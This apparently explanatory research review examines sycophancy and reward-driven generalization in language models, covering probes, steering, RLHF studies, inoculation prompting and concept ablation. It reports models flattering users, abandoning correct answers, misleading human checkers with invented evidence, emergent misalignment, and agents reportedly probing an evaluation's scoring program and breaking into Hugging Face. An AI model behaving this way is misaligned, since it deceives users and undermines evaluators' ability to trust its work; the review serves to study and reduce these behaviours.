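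A linear probe separated sycophantic from non-sycophantic conversations in Gemma with up to 99.6% accuracy, but it could be detecting an apology that the model has already written. A sycophantic reply tends to begin with something like "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies", while a firm one may begin "I understand your doubt, but actually". The probe's accuracy was high even in the early layers, as we would expect if wording were enough to tell the conversations apart. The attention heads with the most accurate probes also attended most to the user's objection and the model's own apologetic phrases.

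Steering is better evidence that some of these activations influence the answer. Pushing selected attention heads away from the sycophancy direction reduced the share of abandoned answers to 34.4% in Gemma and 25.0% in Llama. Random pushes also reduced Llama's rate, to 42.7%, so part of its improvement may not depend on the direction. In some examples, the steered model still apologized for its correct answer but then repeated it, which suggests that the steering affected more than the apology.

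Genadi and colleagues compared their direction with a truthfulness direction from earlier research. Steering Gemma along the truthfulness direction made both its first and second answers more accurate but did not reduce reversals. The two directions were slightly opposed on average, with a cosine similarity of −0.22, where 0 means perpendicular and −1 means opposite. Giving way to a user and getting a fact wrong therefore seem to be partly separate in this model.

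Approval may not be a single concept either. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three kinds of agreement in a Gemma-2 model: agreeing out of warmth, to win favor, and to avoid conflict. The researchers put the model in 948 situations involving social pressure, with a different system prompt for each kind of agreement. The responses were so alike that a classifier reading only the text identified the kind with just 57.8% accuracy, but linear probes separated the three perfectly from layer 14 onward.

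The system prompts don't fully explain the probes' accuracy. When the researchers removed the prompts and used only the situations, accuracy was still 96.7% at layer 18 and reached 100% in later layers. But text about flattery differs from text about a threat of conflict, so the probes may detect the kind of pressure in the text rather than the model's way of giving in to it.

In causal tests, adding the favor-seeking directions to a neutral run produced 98% of the corresponding change in behavior, but adding the conflict-avoiding directions produced only 40%. Removing the directions from a sycophantic run changed little. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the same tendency in several redundant ways. If so, erasing one "approval direction" and seeing no change doesn't show that approval played no part.

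### Does scale sharpen truth, approval or both?

In the quirky models, probes recovered more of the truth as the base models became more capable. This suggests that truth becomes easier to find as models grow, at least up to 12 billion parameters, the size of the largest model tested.

Larger models also represent other people's beliefs better. Steele and colleagues found that three models with about 3 billion parameters could not reliably work out what a character believed from what the character had seen, while three with about 7 billion could. They also cite Trott and colleagues (2026), who tested 41 open models and found that larger ones were more sensitive to what a character would know. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that size and instruction tuning improve belief representations. It adds that irrelevant details of the prompt can change a model's representation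 of someone else's belief, while its representation of what is true is fairly stable.

Models track the truth in these stories more easily than a character's mistaken belief. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models of every size did best when the character knew as much as the observer. Size was not the only influence on performance, because Pythia 12B roughly matched the similarly sized OLMo 2 13B when the character was well informed but not when the character was mistaken.

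None of these studies measured truth and rater approval on the same questions as models grew, so we don't know which one gains more. Even equal growth could matter. In the linear example of gradient descent, doubling the scales of both truth and approval leaves their ratio unchanged but makes the model learn four times as fast. It still learns truth faster at first, but it starts to copy the rater's mistakes after a quarter as many steps.

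### What feedback training has produced

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in five AI assistants from several companies. The assistants gave up correct answers when users questioned them and praised a text more if the user claimed to like it. The researchers then analyzed the human preference data that developers use to train such assistants. Other things being equal, people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, and such a match was among the best predictors of their choice. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic response over a correct one. But the feedback can't be the only cause, because one assistant was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began.

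In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on rewards that stood in for human judgment and then had people check the answers under time limits. The models became better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 18.3 points on programming problems. Some models defended wrong answers with invented or selectively chosen evidence without being instructed to.

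In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the update had done well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it.

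Ibrahim and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) showed that accuracy can suffer even if nobody rewards a false statement. They fine-tuned five models on replies rewritten to sound warmer while keeping the same content. The warmer models' error rates on factual and medical questions were roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and the models were more likely to endorse a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad. Models trained to sound colder did not get worse in this way, so fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the loss.

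The evaluator may also be a program. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

### Three ways to read these results

The same sycophantic answer can come from models that have learned quite different things.

| Reading | What feedback training changed | What we would expect to see |
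|---|---|---|
| The model learned approval | Its judgment of which answers are correct | Errors wherever raters err, with little trace of the truth inside |
| The model kept the truth, but its output follows approval | The step from its judgment to its answer | Activations that still distinguish the correct answer from the one it gives |
| Raters rewarded agreeableness | Its goal, in the direction that the rewards indicated | More flattery when rewards favor pleasant replies and less when they don't |

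Wen, Zhong and colleagues provide the best support for the idea that the model learned approval. Their models misled people who were trying to judge correctness, and no user had stated an opinion for the models to echo. But the training problems were hard, so the models may have given wrong answers because they didn't know the right ones. A model that can't find the answer may learn to write persuasively while its knowledge stays the same. They also found that probes that could detect deliberately planted deception did not generalize to these misleading answers. The models may have lost track of the truth or never known it, or the probes may have learned something too specific.

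Training can change what a model treats as true. Sturgeon and colleagues describe work by Slocum and colleagues (2025), who found that fine-tuning can implant false beliefs that behave much like genuine knowledge, although beliefs that contradict basic facts about the world remain fragile. A rater who keeps rewarding an obscure error might therefore overwrite the correct answer, so that a probe could no longer find it. Rewarding a basic error, such as the claim that Paris is in Japan, would probably be less effective.

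Reversals under pressure fit better with a model that still represents the truth. In the experiment by Genadi and colleagues, the model had just given the correct answer, and steering made its second answer more accurate while barely changing the accuracy of its first. But a reversal may be honest, because an objection, like the professor's opinion in the math problems, can be real evidence of a mistake. The model had no information showing that this user objected to every answer. Objections also led Gemma to correct a mistake on 11% of all questions.

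Evidence from preference data, thumbs-up ratings and warmth training points mainly to raters rewarding agreeableness. A user's thumbs-up doesn't establish that an answer is true. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) argue that developers want assistants to be both supportive and accurate but rarely specify where support should stop. They would call a response sycophantic only if the user gives a cue, the response shifts towards it, and the shift makes the response less faithful to the evidence. By this rule, an assistant may comfort a worried user, but not by leaving a false belief about a medicine uncorrected. Their argument is about how to define sycophancy. A pilot in which people classified 48 items suggests that others can apply the rule, but it doesn't show what training on such labels would do.

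These cases are weaker evidence against the salience hypothesis than they first appear. If raters preferred agreeable answers, a model that gives them has generalized correctly from its labels. The result doesn't tell us which concept the model would have learned from a rater who tried to mark the truth but sometimes got it wrong, like the rater with misconceptions. The misleading answers in the 2024 experiment are more relevant to that question than most of the research on sycophancy.

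The readings can also be true together. Raters may reward agreeableness, and a model may respond by changing what it says while still representing what is true. This seems the most plausible explanation for why an assistant gives up a correct answer as soon as its user expresses doubt. It is less convincing for persuasive errors on hard problems, where nobody has shown that the model represented the right answer.

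### When the truth has the advantage

A more hopeful view is that human feedback will usually teach the truth. Raters are right most of the time, and their mistakes differ from one another. A model also needs the truth to predict many things besides ratings, such as whether a program will run or what an instrument will show. The concept of what a particular rater would endorse has fewer uses, so pretraining should make it less prominent.

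This argument works well for mistakes that raters don't share. If one rater believes the myth about goldfish and another believes the one about brains, no single rule about "the rater" fits all the labels unless the model can identify who wrote each one. If it can't, the errors act more like noise, and the truth is the best simple account of what the labels have in common.

Voting is less reliable against mistakes that many raters share. If five raters vote on each answer and 40% of people hold a misconception, the majority will endorse it 32% of the time, so voting helps a little. If 80% of people hold it, the majority will endorse it 94% of the time, and voting makes the labels worse. A liking for agreement may be shared in this way, since it showed up in preference data collected from many people.

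Whether truth has more uses also depends on the subject. A false belief about arithmetic leads to many bad predictions, because so much other text depends on correct sums. A popular misconception about goldfish affects few other predictions, and the model has to predict a lot of text by people who repeat it. For such topics, popular belief could be at least as useful during pretraining as the truth.

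Even if a rater judges most answers correctly, most of the answers they approve can be wrong when the model rarely answers correctly. Suppose the rater approves every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones. On easy questions, where 90% of the model's answers are correct, only about 1% of the approved answers are wrong. On hard questions, where 5% are correct, about two-thirds of the approved answers are wrong. If the approved wrong answers share a feature, such as a confident tone or invented evidence, reinforcement learning will teach the model to produce it.

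## Does changing a concept's salience change what a model learns?

The best test of whether a concept's salience causes benign generalization is to raise or lower that salience in a base model while keeping the labels fixed. Comparing different models gives weaker evidence, because a model in which truth is more salient usually differs in other ways too, including its size and how much text it was trained on. It is hard to change a concept's salience without also changing the model's abilities, the task format or the amount of training.

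Burns and colleagues printed the supervisor's answer in each prompt. This made a competing rule much easier to learn while keeping the labels fixed, and the student's gains almost disappeared. It is harder to intervene so that the student learns the intended concept instead.

### Reading the task's text before seeing its labels

Students had done worst on reward modeling, so Burns and colleagues tried to make that task more salient before training on weak labels. They took the chatbot responses that raters had compared, discarded the raters' preferences, and trained the base model to predict the text. They hoped for an effect like the one found in earlier research, where a language model trained on online reviews came to represent sentiment prominently.

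PGR rose by about 10–20 percentage points. It reached about 30–40% when the researchers also used true labels to choose when to stop training, which a developer without true labels could not do. The text included the responses that raters had ranked last, so it should not have revealed the raters' preferences. But people or stronger models may have written some of the responses, and the student could have learned from the quality of those responses.

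The extra training also improved models trained on correct labels, so the researchers gave it to the ceiling model too. This doesn't fully separate salience from ability, because the weak supervisor did not get the extra training. Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 61% and the ceiling 70%, for a PGR of 10%. If the extra training makes both large models two points better at judging chatbot responses, they score 63% and 72%, and PGR rises to 25%. An improvement of the reported size could therefore come from ability alone. The researchers did not report how salient the raters' preferences were before and after the extra training.

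A developer can use this method without knowing of any competing concept, but that also means it doesn't single out the intended concept. Text about a task may raise the salience of every relevant concept equally, which in the linear example only speeds up learning.

### Two examples in every prompt

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tried a smaller change. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on weak labels from a much smaller model and then on correct labels, with a fixed total budget for the two. A correct label cost one imaginary dollar and a weak label ten cents. In one version, every training prompt began with two weakly labeled examples. The table gives the best average accuracy on three language tasks at each budget.

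| Budget | Share of weak labels in the best mix | Ordinary fine-tuning | With two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% | 63% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% | 88% |

Only the five-point gain clearly exceeded the variation between training runs. It came at a budget of $65, where all the labels were weak, as we would expect if the examples helped the model find the intended concept. But $65 buys only about 650 weak labels, so the examples may instead have helped the model learn from little data.

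The two examples worked about equally well with weak or correct labels, although the quality of the fine-tuning labels mattered a great deal. The examples therefore probably showed the model what kind of judgment to make, as prompts with random labels can do without fine-tuning. When Burns and colleagues used five examples in a prompt without fine-tuning, weak labels worked worse than correct ones, so fine-tuning may make up for poor examples.

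Mallen and Belrose thought the prompt likely helped by making the task more salient in the model's activations, but they did not measure this. The prompt also changes the format. After two answered questions, a base model is likely to start predicting an answer to the third, and fine-tuning can build on that prediction. One could reasonably call this an increase in salience, but it would make whatever answer the model was inclined to give more prominent, and for the question about brains that might be the popular answer. The method adds no labels and requires no knowledge of a competing concept, but it does nothing to counter one.

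### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

In the linear example, weakening the competing concept protected the model for longer than strengthening the intended one. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, weakens the competing concept directly. As Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, a researcher first finds the direction in the activations that represents the unwanted concept, then removes it while the model trains. If *h* is an activation and *v* is that direction with length 1, the model continues its computation with

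*h* − (*h·v*)*v*.

In the linear example, this sets approval's scale *b* to zero. Truth's part of the prediction then rises to the correlation between truth and the labels and stays there. The correlation is 0.6 if 20% of the statements are disputed, as in the original example, and 0.9 if 5% are, as with the company's rater. Either way, the model classifies every disputed statement correctly no matter how long training continues. The weight on approval never changes, and restoring the direction afterwards would not change the answers.

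This works less well if the two concepts overlap. If their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.6, removing approval shortens truth's direction to 80% of its length, and the model learns truth at 64% of its former speed. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues raise a similar objection, that ablation can remove information the model needs for the task. They also point out that the researcher needs labels for the unwanted concept, and so must already know what it is.

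*Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) reports a useful control for a related method. The researchers split the activations of ClinicalBERT, a model for medical text, into separate features and blocked some of them during fine-tuning. Blocking features related to artifacts in the data improved the model's predictions, while blocking the same number of features related to mortality made them worse. The improvement therefore depended on which features they blocked, not just how many. This is fairly direct evidence that the availability of a competing concept affects what a model learns, although the competing concepts here were data artifacts rather than a rater's beliefs.

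Gilligan-Lee and colleagues also propose a method that doesn't need labels for the unwanted concept. They fine-tune a model normally and find the strongest single direction of change in each set of trained weights. Then they train again from the original pretrained model, removing the part of each update that lies along this direction. The new model keeps any use of the concept that it learned in pretraining but cannot easily add to it.

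They tested this on emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad behavior makes a model misbehave on unrelated topics. With their method, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers and kept 98% of its gain on the coding task. In a much smaller model trained on bad medical advice, the method reduced misalignment about fivefold. It also cut the political drift caused by training on right-leaning financial advice by more than half, and the financial advice improved.

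The method assumes that the unwanted concept dominates the update because the model had assigned a low probability to its link with the task. That is plausible when every coding example seems to come from a malicious author, but less so for the company's rater, whose mistakes affect only 50 of the 1,000 labels and follow beliefs common in human writing. The largest change might then come from learning to mark true answers, in which case the method would suppress the intended concept. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues say their guarantee is empty when the assumption fails, and suggest inspecting the direction before removing it, which again requires someone to recognize an unwanted concept.

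### Asking for the unwanted behavior

Inoculation prompting does almost the reverse of ablation. The developer keeps the flawed answers in the training data but adds an instruction requesting the flaw, then drops the instruction when using the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school math solutions written in Spanish and in all capitals. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits. When each training example included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered other questions in English, often in capitals. When the instruction asked for capitals instead, the model learned to answer in Spanish without capitals.

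Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behavior. In support of this, an instruction telling a model that its code often contained subtle errors greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code, while a closely matched placebo instruction that didn't mention errors did not.

In another experiment, researchers taught a small Qwen model new associations beforehand. They trained it to answer in Spanish when told "You are Bob" and in capitals when told "You are Alice", then trained it on the capitalized Spanish solutions. "You are Bob" now worked about as well as an explicit request for Spanish, which it had not done before the first stage of training. The new association had therefore changed the effect of the same instruction and answers. This is close to the ideal test, but "You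 are Alice" had a weaker effect, and an association with a name is not the same as a concept's salience.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested cases closer to the rater problem in a separate paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*. In one, they trained a Llama model to score restaurant reviews, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores. The test data reversed this pattern. The best instruction, which told the model during training to expect higher scores for ambiance, recovered most of the accuracy lost because of the pattern. Instructions that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance did much worse.

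In another test, a small Gemma model learned to praise users and solve math problems. The user's proposed answer was always correct in training, so the labels also fit the rule "agree with the user." Training with instructions such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the model less likely to confirm wrong answers, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the training task. But changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Most instructions to praise the user reduced the praise but not the sycophancy.

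The developer must therefore know the unwanted behavior fairly precisely. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions that drew out more of that behavior before training tended to work better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the base model did not follow the instructions at all, so this way of choosing them failed. Preliminary experiments on coding and toxic replies suggested that the protection may weaken with longer training, as a head start would.

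These results complicate the idea that a more salient concept is always easier to learn. Preventative steering is a clear example. It replaces each activation *h* with *h* + *αv* during training, where *v* is the unwanted direction. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) includes it as a comparison, with strengths *α* of 1 and 5. Ablation subtracts a direction that steering would add, yet researchers use both to keep a model from learning the same concept. Ablation removes a feature the model could come to rely on, while steering and inoculation supply the unwanted behavior from outside, which leaves less error for training to correct.

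Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, call this "explaining away" a concept. They treat a reward as a sum of scores for separate concepts. If a prompt or steering vector already produces a concept, the model doesn't need to learn it to earn the reward. They planted traits such as overconfidence and conflict avoidance in 5% of the training data for Llama 3.1 8B. Inoculation, steering and a direct correction to the reward substantially reduced the traits, but deleting the words that expressed them was less reliable for broad traits.

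Their derivation assumes that the rewarded concepts are statistically independent, which truth and approval are not. The linear example shows why this matters. Let the training prompt add an amount *p* to the prediction, so that

*f* = *uT* + *vA* + *p*.

If the prompt tells the model to answer exactly as the rater would, *p* equals *A* and already matches every label, so training teaches the model nothing about truth or approval. If the prompt describes only the rater's mistakes, *p* equals *A* − *T*, which is zero wherever the rater is right. That leaves *A* − *p* = *T* to learn, so with enough training the model follows truth alone, whatever the scales. To inoculate against rater approval, the company would therefore need to describe its rater's mistakes, because an instruction such as "answer as this rater would" could keep the model from learning from the correct labels as well as the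 wrong ones.

### When the inoculated behavior returns

Tan and colleagues had already found that some prompts could bring the unwanted behavior back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) examined this further by training GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The models seemed well behaved on standard tests, but some gave misaligned answers when the prompt said "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The original model and one trained on secure code did not react this way.

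A second experiment trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" as the inoculation prompt. Models trained without inoculation identified themselves as Hitler 31% of the time. When the prompt was absent, seven of ten inoculated models did so at most 1% of the time. When it was present, the models where inoculation had worked did so close to 100% of the time. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often brought the behavior back. Inoculation changed when the persona appeared, and in some contexts made it more likely than training without inoculation did.

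GPT-4.1 did better when it was trained on false trivia answers that it had written itself under the inoculation prompt. It then gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the original prompt, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. It gave none under harmless or opposite prompts. But training Qwen3-32B on its own answers did not help substantially. Including written reasoning in the training data reduced the problem but did not remove it.

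*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the technique earlier, between pretraining and fine-tuning, and uses a newly learned word as the cue. Prompts that resembled the training prompts still raised misalignment. On questions like those in training, the rate rose from 0.21 to between 0.38 and 0.51, depending on the cue.

The model's internal state may explain which prompts have this effect. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts brought back more of the behavior when they produced activations closer to those from inoculated training. Activation similarity predicted the behavior's return better than similarity in wording or meaning. The evidence is correlational and covers two behaviors in Qwen2.5 models, but it suggests that the unwanted behavior remains available and becomes tied to certain internal states.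 For example, an inoculated model might reject the claim about brains in an ordinary conversation but accept it whenever a prompt mentions raters.

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes using the inoculation prompt only for examples that mix wanted and unwanted behavior. A smaller set of clean examples then shows the model what to do when a prompt doesn't request the unwanted behavior. This keeps training data that a filter would discard. But the most useful clean examples for the company would be misconceptions with correct labels, which its rater cannot provide.

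### Letting the model choose which examples need labels

Another remedy is to label examples on which the competing rules disagree. *Active Learning Helps Pretrained Models Learn the Intended Task* (Tamkin, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022) used an image model to find such examples. The researchers trained the model on a few labeled pictures, requested labels for the pictures on which it was least confident, and repeated the process. The designer did not have to know which competing rule the model might learn.

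In one dataset, 95% of land birds and water birds appeared against matching backgrounds in training, but only half did in the test. Labeling pictures the model was uncertain about gave accuracy 11 percentage points higher than labeling pictures chosen at random, and about 25 points higher on birds against mismatched backgrounds. This method matched the final accuracy of random choice with a fifth as many labels. It also selected birds against mismatched backgrounds far more often than expected by chance.

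Unpretrained models of the same design gained nothing from this procedure, and some did worse. Linear classifiers also separated the combinations of bird and background much more accurately in the pretrained models. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps by making both features easy to read, so the model becomes uncertain when they conflict. These results support the claim that pretraining supplies the relevant concepts, but the suggested explanation doesn't require the intended concept to be more prominent than the other. The procedure also changes the training examples, so it can't isolate how salience affects what a model learns from fixed labels.

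The benefit may be smaller for language tasks. When Mallen and Belrose used uncertainty to choose which examples received correct labels, accuracy rose from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257 and did not improve at the other budgets in the table.

Tamkin and colleagues used the datasets' own labels, and a person labeling a duck can recognize it even in a forest. The company's rater can't similarly tell a true claim from a popular misconception. A model that represents both truth and popular belief should be uncertain about the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. It would ask for a label on that claim, the most informative one to ask about, but the rater would wrongly mark it true.

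The model's choices could even make the training set worse. If they raised the share of disputed claims from 5% to 30%, truth's scale in the linear example would have to be 1.58 times approval's, instead of 1.05 times, for truth to lead at first. In the Bayesian example, truth's initial 100-bit advantage would last about 125 labels instead of 486.

The choices would still be useful if the company sent those questions to an expert or checked them by experiment. It would have to do so early, because the model's uncertainty depends on how far training has gone. With scales of 3 and 1, the linear model is exactly undecided about disputed claims when approval catches up with truth. By the end of the earlier table, it gives the rater's answer on them almost as confidently as it answers ordinary claims, so its uncertainty would do little to single them out.
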